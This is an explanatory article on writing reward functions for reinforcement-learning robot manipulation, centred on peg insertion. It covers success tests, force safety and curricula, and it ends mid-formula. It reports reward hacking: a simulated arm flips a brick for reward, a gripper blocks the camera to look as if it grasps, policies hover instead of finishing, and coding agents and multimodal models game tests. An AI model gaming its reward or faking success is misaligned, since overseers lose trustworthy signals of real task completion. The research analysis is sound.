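# Reward specification in reinforcement learning for safe and precise robot manipulation

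## Why a manipulation task is hard to write as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Roboticists use this method to teach arms to push, wipe, fasten and fit parts together, tasks for which the right motion is hard to write down in advance. The engineer instead writes a reward function, the formula that calculates the reward. Training then favours whatever behaviour scores highest under that formula, including behaviour the engineer would have ruled out had they thought of it.

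### The learning loop

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. At time step t the robot is in some state, which covers the positions and speeds of the arm and the parts and the forces between them. It takes an action, receives a reward r_t and arrives in a new state. The policy is the learned rule that picks the action. A physical robot never has the full state, only noisy sensor readings, so in practice the policy works from those. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

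J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here E is the average over all the ways an attempt (an "episode") can go, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) sets γ to 0.999, has the robot make 60 decisions a second, and gives 5 points for a completed insertion. Those 5 points add about 2.4 to the return if they arrive after 12 seconds but only 1.1 after 25, so the discount factor already builds in a preference for speed.

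One small task shows most of the difficulties. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang et al., 2024) trained a robot arm to put a round peg, 8 mm in diameter, into a socket 8.5 mm across, which leaves 0.25 mm on each side when the peg is centred. The robot's estimate of the socket's position can be wrong by up to 5 mm. The peg counts as inserted when it is laterally centred and its bottom is within 1 mm of the socket's base, 24 mm below the rim.

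The simplest reward for this task is sparse, with 1 when the peg is in the hole and 0 otherwise. This is unambiguous, but an untrained policy almost never receives the 1. In FORGE, the hand starts somewhere in a 4 cm square above the hole. If the robot pushed the peg straight down from a random point in that square, the peg would go in about once in 8,000 tries, even if it were perfectly upright. Thousands of episodes could therefore pass without a reward to learn from.

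A dense reward also scores the steps before completion. For their own simulated peg, with a looser 2 mm clearance, Varin and colleagues used

r = −‖Δp‖² − ‖Δθ‖²

where Δp is the distance from the peg's tip to its goal in the hole and Δθ the angle between the peg and the hole. Every movement toward the goal now raises the score. Noseworthy and colleagues mix the two kinds. Their reward grows as matching points on the peg and on its target position come together, and it includes a bonus when the peg is centred on top of the hole and another when the task succeeds. They found that the bonuses made learning more robust when the position estimate was poor.

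Dense rewards require more design work. *ConCent* (2026) lists what someone had to set separately for each task in one hand-designed insertion reward: the hole's position, the height of a fully seated part, the size and distance scale of every term, and the threshold for success. A reward based on distance can also increase when the robot does the wrong thing. In *InsertAnything* (2026), setting the peg down beside the hole reduced the height error and so raised the reward without any insertion. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly while failing to do what the designers wanted.

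The quantities a reward can use also depend on where the trials take place. On a physical robot the contacts are real, but trials are slow, parts break, and somebody has to measure everything the formula refers to. Simulation avoids most of these problems. He and Deng ran 512 simulated robots in parallel, and one training run came to roughly 39 million decisions, or about 180 hours of non-stop insertion by a single arm. A simulator also holds exact values for every position and force. Noseworthy and colleagues computed their penalty for excessive force from the simulator's true contact force, while the policy received only a noisy reading. The difficulty comes at sim-to-real transfer, when the policy moves to a physical robot whose friction, joints and controller differ from the simulated ones. To prepare for this, Noseworthy and colleagues varied those properties at random during training.

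### What an engineer wants from the peg

An engineer who sets up this insertion wants the peg to reach full depth without jamming, with low contact forces and no damage to the peg or socket. The engineer also wants the arm never to press against a person, and would like the job to take seconds. FORGE's success test checks depth and centring. A peg that jams permanently fails the test in the same way as one that never enters the hole, while a peg that jams and is then forced to full depth passes. Speed matters only through a ten-second limit on the episode. The simulated state consists of the gripper, the two parts, the contact force and some physical constants. It doesn't include people, so a reward computed from it cannot penalize touching somebody's hand.

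Success rate alone can miss a large difference in how much force two policies apply. Noseworthy and colleagues compared their FORGE policies on a real robot with their own version of IndustReal, an earlier framework whose policies receive no force readings. In 45 peg trials each, FORGE succeeded 84% of the time and IndustReal 82%, a difference well within experimental error. Peak force averaged 12.8 newtons for FORGE and 21.2 for IndustReal.

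He and Deng also score task completion and compliance with a force limit separately. Their simulated robot inserts a peg into a bore tilted by about 17°, and a trial counts as compliant only if the force along the bore never exceeds a stated limit. The policies completed 96.5% of insertions and complied in 85.8% of trials. When the limit was set to 5.5 N, lower than any used in training, most insertions still reached full depth, but none complied.

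At 6.5 N, the tightest force limit used in training, a policy that received the limit as an input stayed within it in 36.9% of trials, compared with 3.1% for an otherwise identical policy without that input. Both policies still completed the insertion.

A robot can keep behaving unsafely even when it nominally succeeds at its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the characteristic problems of robotic manipulation, and the peg is a small example of it.

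### Precision and safety

For a task like this, precision is best understood as position error relative to clearance. An error of 5 mm hardly matters when a robot sets a mug on a table, but it is ten times the clearance for the 8 mm peg. *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019) notes that clearances are usually smaller than the uncertainty of the robot's position sensing and control, so position control alone is not enough. The robot has to search for the hole by touch or sight, then work the peg down by responding to force.

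Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, measured how often a peg insertion succeeds as the clearance shrinks. In simulation, their method inserted a 12 mm peg in 99.0% of trials at 1.0 mm of clearance, 93.1% at 0.1 mm and 74.8% at 0.02 mm. On hardware, with no error in the hole's position, it succeeded in all 50 trials at 0.1 mm and in 29 of 50 at 0.02 mm. In 285 of the 294 hardware failures, which include those of a conventional controller tested alongside, the peg entered the hole and then jammed.

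Half a millimetre is forgiving by current standards. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot agent inserted three steel pegs into unchamfered holes with 0.1 mm of clearance, tilting a corner in before turning each peg upright. Success was judged from the depth the agent measured with the arm and from images of the upright pegs, again without considering force.

Safety is a looser word. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call a task contact-rich when it needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other, and they distinguish several kinds of safety for such tasks. Three bear directly on the peg:

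- **Contact force and energy.** Bounds on how large a force is, how fast it rises and how much energy the robot puts into what it touches.
- **State and motion.** Limits on joint positions, speeds and torques.
- **People nearby.** Limits on contact pressure, speed and distance, for which the standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 set out requirements.

Zhang and colleagues also separate physical safety from what they call semantic safety, the choice of a sensible and harmless plan. A robot can pick the right peg and the right hole and still press too hard. A robot that learns on hardware can also do damage while it explores, before anyone deploys it.

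Force, energy, speed and separation distance are measured in different units, but a reward function adds them into a single number. Its designer must therefore decide how much force to accept for each millimetre of progress. Some limits, such as those that protect people, are poorly suited to this kind of trade-off.

### What contact does to a specification

An error of half a millimetre hardly matters in free air, but at the rim of the hole it can decide whether the peg drops in or lands on metal. The underlying difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is that the equations of motion switch abruptly as parts go from free movement to impact, sticking and sliding, and that a position command into a stiff surface produces a large force. If an arm resists displacement like a spring of 20,000 newtons per metre, a target half a millimetre inside a rigid surface produces 10 N, and a target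 5 mm inside produces 100 N. The peg barely moves in either case, so a reward based on distance barely changes.

Jamming also makes the reward harder to write. *Compare Contact Model-based Control and Contact Model-free Learning* (2019), a survey of peg-in-hole methods, describes it as a condition in which the forces and moments on the peg are in the wrong proportions. Two pegs at the same depth and angle can therefore behave differently depending on how the robot is pushing them, but a reward based only on distance and angle would be the same for both.

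Cameras do not supply all the information needed to judge whether a manipulation task has succeeded. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) connected a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to a robot arm with force sensing. They note that cameras give useful evidence of alignment and depth but do not directly measure contact force, and that the state of contact can change within tens of milliseconds. For real connectors, they counted an insertion as successful only if the plug reached its mechanical stop, even if it already looked seated.

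Their simulated insertion test shows that similar success rates can result from very different behavior. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with force readings and 7 of 10 without them, which is no real difference in so small a sample. But seven of the eight successes with force readings came during careful alignment, while all seven without them depended on a forced final push. Force readings are also ambiguous, because force can rise from the intended contact or from a collision, and telling the two apart requires knowledge of the task.

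Most of the robots described so far manage contact partly through impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper pulled toward a target position. The policy chooses the target, and a fast low-level controller computes the force:

F = k(x_target − x) − d·v

where x is the hand's position, v its velocity, k the stiffness of the virtual spring and d its damping. If the target lies inside a solid surface, the arm leans on the surface with a force set by the stiffness and the distance, and a soft spring keeps that force modest. In FORGE the policy sends targets 15 times a second and the controller runs 1,000 times a second. Noseworthy and colleagues also limit how far away the target can be, which in training capped the commanded force at between 6.4 and 20 N. The arrangement helps learning too: with one standard algorithm, Varin and colleagues reached their insertion criterion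 in 0.14 million steps using impedance control and 0.46 million using direct motor torques. It does not settle the question of force, however. When Noseworthy and colleagues trained policies without a force penalty and ran them at two stiffness settings, 400 and 600, the mean force rose from 6.9 to 10.7 N. Part of a robot's gentleness lies in settings that the reward function does not contain.

A specification for the peg task therefore needs several parts, and the known ways of scoring well without doing the task are the best guide to what each part must withstand. The success test defines what counts as inserted. A reward for progress guides the policy towards insertion, ideally without changing which behaviour is best. A penalty on contact force discourages pressing too hard, and constraints and safety filters enforce limits that the policy should not exceed for any amount of progress.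 Where nobody can write a formula, a reward model trained on human judgements or images can supply the reward, though a policy trained against such a model may learn to exploit its errors. Engineers now share the work of writing and checking the specification with language models and coding agents.

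## How robots score well without doing the task

Reward hacking happens when a robot scores well on the reward an engineer wrote without doing what the engineer intended. Researchers call the written reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward, and training uses only the proxy. Engineers usually can't write out the full true reward for a physical task, so they tend to discover where the proxy differs from it by watching what the robot does.

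### Documented failures

The best-known manipulation case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movement almost never produced a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.25 for a grasp. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, since they reasoned that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in one version the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

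*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's underside. The post implies that the reward grew with the underside's height, but according to a correction in the comments, the arm received a fixed amount once the underside passed 3 cm. That explains why the arm only flipped the brick, since placing it upside down on the other one would have earned no more. The failure makes it obvious that a fuller test would also check that the brick's top is above its bottom and that its underside lines up with the top of the other brick.

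The camera angle can mislead someone who judges a robot only from images. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to grasp an object from people's choices between pairs of short videos. The robot moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

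That case comes from OpenAI's post, although Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to the research paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The paper describes a related limitation that matters more for the peg. The standard reward functions for its simulated robots penalised large motor torques, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed those penalties because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Contact force is also invisible on video, and added lines would not reveal it.

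A reward can also measure the right thing correctly but omit something the robot should avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, a hypothetical robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The reward has no term for the vase, so the robot gains by breaking it if that saves even a little time. The engineer can add a penalty for the vase, but can't list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. In peg insertion the missing term is often force, as in the FORGE comparison, where two sets of policies succeeded about equally often but differed widely in peak force.

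A general penalty on changing the environment would avoid the need to list each change to penalize, but Amodei and colleagues saw problems with the versions they considered. If the robot is penalized for any difference from the starting state, it has an incentive to stop people from changing things. Penalizing differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a known safe policy as the baseline, which for an insertion task could be a slow conventional controller.

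Sometimes the fault lies in the simulator. Simulated parts sink into each other slightly, because a simulator fast enough for training computes contact only approximately. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, warn that a policy can exploit such errors and learn movements that fail on a real robot. They trained on pegs 8 to 16 mm across with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm, so an overlap of 1 mm is larger than the whole gap. In each episode their program took 1,000 sample points on and inside the peg and found how deep any of them went into the socket's material. They discarded episodes in which this depth exceeded 1 mm. For the others, they multiplied the return by

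1 − tanh(d / ε)

where d is the greatest overlap in the episode and ε a constant, so that deeper overlap earned less. Policies trained with both steps inserted the peg in 84.9% to 87.6% of simulated trials, depending on how much overlap a success was allowed to involve. With only one of the steps, or neither, success stayed at or below 40%.

This is good evidence that the correction works, but weaker evidence that the uncorrected policies cheated. Those policies did not score well even when Tang and colleagues counted every success regardless of overlap, as they would have if they had learned to push the peg through the socket wall. Krakovna and colleagues describe a clearer exploit, in which a simulated walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They treat such bugs as false assumptions about the environment, which a designer can also make about the real world.

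The remedy depends on where the fault lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which need a new formula, from environments that allow behavior they shouldn't, which need a bug fix or an explicit constraint. The boundary is fuzzy. For example, Tang and colleagues handled a physics error by changing the reward rather than correcting the physics.

### Why hovering can pay more than finishing

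Popov and colleagues also found that their arm sometimes held the brick without stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The same thing can happen with the peg.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the robot earns a reward for closeness, which is 0.9 when the peg is just above the hole and 1 when it is fully seated. Insertion adds a bonus of 10 and ends the episode. A robot that hovers above the hole for the whole episode collects 200 × 0.9 = 180, while one that hovers as it searches and completes the insertion at step 50 collects 50 × 0.9 + 10 = 55. Hovering scores higher because the bonus equals only about 11 steps of hovering reward, and finishing at step 50 forfeits 150 steps of it.

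More generally, with a closeness reward c, a time limit of T steps and a bonus B, finishing at step k pays more than hovering only if

B > c (T − k)

which here means a bonus above 135. The engineer could also charge for each step or change when the episode ends. The table shows the undiscounted return in each case, and includes a robot that hovers for as long as possible and inserts the peg on the last step.

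| Change | Hover throughout | Insert at step 50 | Insert at last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 55 | 190 |
| Bonus of 150 | 180 | 195 | 330 |
| Cost of 1 per step | −20 | 5 | −10 |
| Time limit of 60 steps | 54 | 55 | 64 |
| Episode continues after insertion | 180 | 205 | 190 |

The larger bonus makes insertion worthwhile, but the robot can still collect more reward by delaying it. Discounting can remove this incentive. With a discount factor of 0.99, earlier insertion yields a higher return once the bonus exceeds about 90. Anyone who changes the time limit also has to reset the bonus, since at 400 steps the break-even value for finishing at step 50 rises from 135 to 315. A large bonus also makes mistakes in the success test more harmful, and it can outweigh a force penalty that was adequate before.

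A step penalty of 1 makes every step before insertion a small loss, which encourages the robot to finish quickly, but also to end the episode quickly if it can't finish. If dropping the peg also ends the episode, a robot that drops it at step 5 loses only 0.5, compared with 20 for hovering, so a policy that hasn't yet learned to insert the peg may learn to drop it. Once the step penalty exceeds about 1.12, dropping the peg at step 5 earns a higher total reward than inserting it at step 50. The workable range is narrow, from 0.9 to 1.12.

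A robot can also avoid further step penalties by ending the episode with a false success. The published training recipe for Robometer, a reward model that scores robot videos, combines a penalty for each step with a rule that ends the episode when the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that rule on a drawer-opening task. The rule fired on 73% of successful executions and on 89% of executions in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

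A shorter time limit barely works in the example, because it leaves only ten spare steps for a robot that needs to search for the hole. Letting the episode continue after insertion, with 1 point per step for a seated peg, is the only change in the table that rewards early insertion without a step penalty or discounting. It beats hovering by 25 points spread over 150 steps, so hovering scores higher again if the arm keeps pressing on the seated peg and incurs a force penalty of more than 0.17 per step. The program must also give the bonus only once, or the robot can pull the peg out and reinsert it for another 10 points. An engineer can avoid much of this by rewarding changes in closeness instead of closeness itself, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

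### When contact costs too much

A robot may also avoid touching a part because contact risks a large penalty. In one simulated task, Varin and colleagues had an arm push a block 30 cm long, 6 cm high and 2 cm thick without tipping it over. A hard push topples the block, and the robot then receives a large penalty at every remaining step. They report that without suitable compliance, training can produce a policy that avoids the block altogether.

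The penalty in that task is reasonable, since a toppled block is a failure, but an untrained policy has little control over how hard it pushes. For the peg, suppose touching the rim incurs an average force penalty of 1 point, and early in training one touch in fifty leads to an insertion worth 10. Each touch then has an expected value of 10/50 − 1 = −0.8, so the policy scores higher by avoiding the rim. It then no longer gets the experience that would improve its odds of insertion.

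With one standard learning algorithm, Varin and colleagues' pushing policy met their success criterion after 0.21 million steps under impedance control, which is softer, and after 0.59 million under direct motor torques. With a second algorithm, the policy never met the criterion under direct torques. A penalty that stops learning on a stiff arm could therefore be harmless on a compliant one.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

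It would be useful to know in advance which proxies a policy cannot exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

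A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if their combined value to the owner is no more than that of the least valuable room the proxy rewards.

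For larger sets of policies the result is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains an open region, meaning that every small variation on some policy is also in the set, then an unhackable proxy must be trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, and an equivalent one ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on the fact that return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

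J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

where F^π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which the return rises fastest as the visit counts change. If two rewards have different directions, and the policy can vary freely, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open region.

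If the engineer cares about force, this result almost certainly applies to a peg-insertion reward that omits it. Some possible policy inserts the peg slightly faster than another by pressing harder than the engineer would accept.

An engineer choosing among a finite set of policies, such as ten fixed controllers, could in principle use a simplified reward safely. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that any finite set with at least two distinct policies has an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward that separates them must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The same work extends the impossibility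 result to policies trained in an inaccurate learned model of the environment, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets there.

Skalse and colleagues are clear that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts pairs of policies that training may never reach, and the theorems assume finitely many states and actions, which a robot arm does not have. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing two rewards are hackable does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad.

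*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and true rewards are correlated, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. For the peg, the base policy could be one that imitates human demonstrations. If further training makes insertion faster but damages more sockets, the comparison can reveal this if someone measures the damage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by training the policy against a set of plausible proxies, so that it gains less from the errors of any single one.

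### Whether stronger learners exploit rewards more

A flaw in a reward does harm only once a policy learns to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how this depends on the policy's capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated problems: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then varied the size of the policy network and, in some cases, the training time, the precision of the policy's actions or the quality of its observations. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and the fall was abrupt with four of those.

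In one traffic problem, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true objective was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because the more numerous highway cars could keep moving quickly.

Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three types, which carry over to the peg:

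- **Misweighting.** The proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions, such as a force penalty that is too small.
- **Wrong quantity.** The proxy measures something else in place of what matters, as with the brick's height and the grasp.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too few places, for instance force along the hole but not sideways.

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, and measuring the wrong quantity lowered it in three of four. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that engineers should check what a reward term measures before tuning its weight.

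None of these problems involves a robot arm, but two of the findings are worrying for robot manipulation. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration left its proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered its true reward, and precise insertion also needs fine control. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the problems even when hacking occurred, so checking that the two usually rise together would not have revealed the hacking.

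Later results with language models point partly the other way. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that larger models hacked less, but its 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the improved reward and clean data.

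The difference may come from how much information the learner has about the task. *SpecBench* attributes part of the improvement to stronger models being better at inferring the intention behind the specification and its tests. A small network trained from scratch on joint angles and contact forces has no task description to interpret, so Pan and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for the peg policies described so far.

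## The success test: tolerances and all-or-nothing rewards

A sparse reward, given only when the robot finishes the task, is one way to avoid rewarding it for hovering above the hole. But the specification then depends almost entirely on the success test. If the test accepts a badly seated peg, nothing else in the reward will correct the mistake.

### Position, angle and depth

For rigid parts, the test usually compares where the part is with where it should be once assembled. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trained simulated arms on tasks such as inserting rods and threading nuts. It required the part's angle, sideways position and depth each to fall within a set range.

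Each condition rules out a different false success. A test of depth alone could accept a peg standing beside the socket, and a test of sideways position alone would accept a peg resting on top of the hole. The angle matters less for the 8 mm peg, since a round peg 24 mm deep in an 8.5 mm hole can tilt only about 1.2°. It matters more for a BNC connector, a cable plug that must turn after insertion to lock.

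A test can also be too strict. In the same work, one policy repeatedly dropped a nut onto its bolt, flipping it each time, instead of seating it. The researchers suspected the success test, which accepted the nut only one way up even though it works either way. The policy completed the task after they removed that condition and retuned the size of the arm's movements. Because they made both changes, it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the test.

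### How much error to allow

The right tolerance depends on the part. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) counted a simulated box as delivered if it ended within 7 cm of its target. The box was 5 cm wide, so it could pass the test without covering the target. This tolerance was enough to show that a robot had learned to push, but it is 140 times the 0.5 mm clearance of the 8 mm peg.

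Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, used a tolerance of 1 mm for 20 different assembly tasks. For a peg in a 24 mm hole, 1 mm short of the bottom means about 96% inserted, which is probably fine. For a nut it can mean something quite different. A nut advances along its bolt by one pitch, the distance between neighbouring threads, for each full turn, so

turns remaining = distance remaining / pitch

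A nut that stops 1 mm short of its final position may look nearly tight, but it clamps nothing. A 1 mm tolerance allows the nut to be up to half a turn short on a standard 16 mm bolt, which has a 2 mm thread pitch, and about 1.4 turns short on a standard 4 mm bolt, which has a 0.7 mm pitch.

Adding an angle condition doesn't fix this by itself, because a nut has the same orientation after every full turn. A tighter depth tolerance would help. The engineer would need a tolerance of about 0.17 mm to be sure that a nut on the 2 mm thread is within 30° of its final angle. But a simulator may not be accurate enough for that, since IndustReal had to allow parts to overlap by up to 1 mm. Counting turns or measuring the tightening torque would give better evidence.

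### Who measures success, and when

A simulator can give the exact position of every part, but a success test on a real robot has to use something the hardware can measure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks*, Inoue, De Magistris and colleagues (2017) trained a real arm to insert a 35 mm steel peg into a hole with 0.01 mm of clearance. The arm's position was accurate only to 0.06 mm, so they couldn't use sideways position to test for success and used height instead. A drop of 0.5 mm meant that the peg had found the hole, and a drop of 19 mm meant that it was inserted.

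The height was calculated from the arm's joint angles, so it was the hand's height rather than the peg's. If the peg slipped upwards in the gripper, the hand could descend without the peg going any deeper. Other robots detect success with a classifier on camera images, a prediction from the policy itself (as in FORGE), or a check written by a coding agent.

The timing of the test matters too. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked the object's position at the end of the episode, so a puck that slid across the target and kept going did not count. AlphaNIST pays the reward and ends the episode as soon as the part comes within 1 mm, even if the gripper is still holding it. A peg in a deep hole will probably stay there, but a badly balanced part may fall when the robot lets go. To guard against this, an engineer can require the part to stay in place for half a second with the gripper open.

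A robot's success rate also depends on how evaluators count trials. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) let a real robot keep retrying and counted a failure only when a person had to step in. By that standard, it inserted a peg in 35 of 41 trials, but it succeeded on the first try in only 9 of those. They also excluded any trial in which the robot pushed hard enough to tear the socket from its mounting, because the policy had learned with a fixed socket. This exclusion removes the most violent attempts from the success rate.

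### The arithmetic of rare success

A good test is still of little use for training if the robot almost never passes it. For the 8 mm peg, if each attempt has a one in 8,000 chance of success, 512 simulated robots would succeed about once every 16 rounds of attempts, and a million would succeed about 130 times per round.

Those odds assume that the robot already holds the peg upright. If it must also pick the peg up, and succeeds by chance once in 1,000 attempts, the combined odds fall to one in 8 million. Each further stage lowers the odds by another factor, so more computing power alone is soon not enough.

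Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which the learner flips one bit at a time to match a target string. A standard algorithm, rewarded only for a complete match, solved it for strings of up to 13 bits. A 13-bit string has 8,192 possible settings, while a 40-bit string has about a trillion.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, worked out how learning time grows in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The learner chooses a single number in each episode and earns a noticeable reward only near a target value. Let d be its starting distance from the target, divided by the effective width of the rewarded region, which includes the learner's own random variation. In the simplest version, when d is well above 1, the learning time is roughly proportional to

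e^(d²/2) / d²

Doubling d from 3 to 6 multiplies the time by roughly 100,000. With a dense reward, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so doubling the distance adds a small fixed amount. A robot arm is far more complicated than this model, and in a richer version the time can grow much more slowly. But the formula suggests two remedies, starting closer to the target or widening the region that earns a reward.

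Hindsight experience replay, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets a robot learn from failed attempts. If the robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the program stores the attempt a second time as if that place had been the goal, so the failure also provides an example of success. With this method, simulated arms learned to push, slide and lift objects from a binary reward. For lifting, the researchers also started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling the goal seems less helpful for the peg, because an attempt that ends beside the hole teaches the robot how to reach that spot but not how to get the peg in.

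### Starting near the end

Recent work on assembly mostly changes where episodes begin. If the peg starts two-thirds of the way into the hole, a clumsy downward push will often complete the insertion, and the policy gets its first rewards. Once it can do this reliably, it has a good chance of succeeding from the rim, because it only needs to reach a state from which it can already finish.

Florensa, Held and colleagues automated this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their program began with one completed state and made short random movements from it to find nearby starting states. It kept the starts from which the current policy succeeded sometimes but not always, then moved outwards from those. The method assumes that random movements can undo the task, which is reasonable for a loose ring on a peg but less so for a part that snaps into place.

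Inoue and colleagues did something similar by hand on their real robot. The peg started in the gripper, touching the plate 1 mm from the hole, and they increased the distance to 3 mm only after the robot had learned the easier version. They trained for at most 230 episodes at each stage, and the robot then succeeded in all 100 trials of every condition they tested.

Yin and colleagues dropped the explicit ordering. Their method, OmniReset, prepares four groups of starting states in advance: the hand away from the part, the hand next to it, the part held in the air, and the part at or near its goal. To make the last group, the program puts the part in its finished position and knocks it loose with small random forces. Training draws from all four groups at once, and the robot still learns to succeed from states near the goal first and from more distant states later, although no one programmed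 that order.

The near-goal states appear to be essential. *A Balanced Data Diet* trained policies to insert a 16 mm rod, and they succeeded in 96% of trials that began with the rod loose in the workspace. Policies trained without near-goal starts never succeeded. Starts also have to be physically plausible. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) found that states built to satisfy contact constraints worked significantly better than random ones, which rarely include useful arrangements such as an object held still between two limbs.

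### Practising what the policy can almost do

A large collection of starting states creates a new problem, because at any given time most are too easy or too hard. Policy updates typically depend on how an attempt's result differs from the result expected from that start. If the policy always fails from some start, each attempt scores 0 when 0 was expected, so the policy doesn't change. The same is true when it always succeeds.

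The useful starts are therefore those with mixed results. If p is the success rate from a start, *No Regrets* (2024) measures how much the policy can learn there as

p(1 − p)

The first factor, p, is the chance of a successful example, and the second, 1 − p, is the room for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and it is largest when p is one half. Researchers who train language models on problems with right and wrong answers use the same idea. A group of G attempts at one question provides no signal if they all end the same way, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this is under 1% when p is one half, but 92% when p is 1%.

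*A Balanced Data Diet* applied this to robots under the name success-guided sampling. The method recorded the last 100 results from each of 32,768 starting states and favoured states with intermediate success rates. With about a million simulated robots threading a nut onto a bolt, it reached 70% success, compared with 6% with uniform sampling.

The gain was much smaller on the task closest to the running example. With 32,000 simulations, only guided sampling ever inserted the 16 mm rod, but with 256,000, both methods succeeded about 98% of the time. Guided sampling therefore mainly saves computing time on a plain insertion. It seems to matter more for long tasks with awkward contact.

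### AlphaNIST

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues combined these methods in AlphaNIST. The name comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Assembly Task Board 1 has 20 parts to fit, including pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors. The smallest are 4 mm across, and some have no clearance. A single policy learned all 20 tasks in simulation. It received the shapes of the part, its mating piece and the robot as clouds of surface points, but no label identifying the task.

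The reward at each step is

r = s − c(‖a‖² + ‖q̇‖² + ‖τ‖²)

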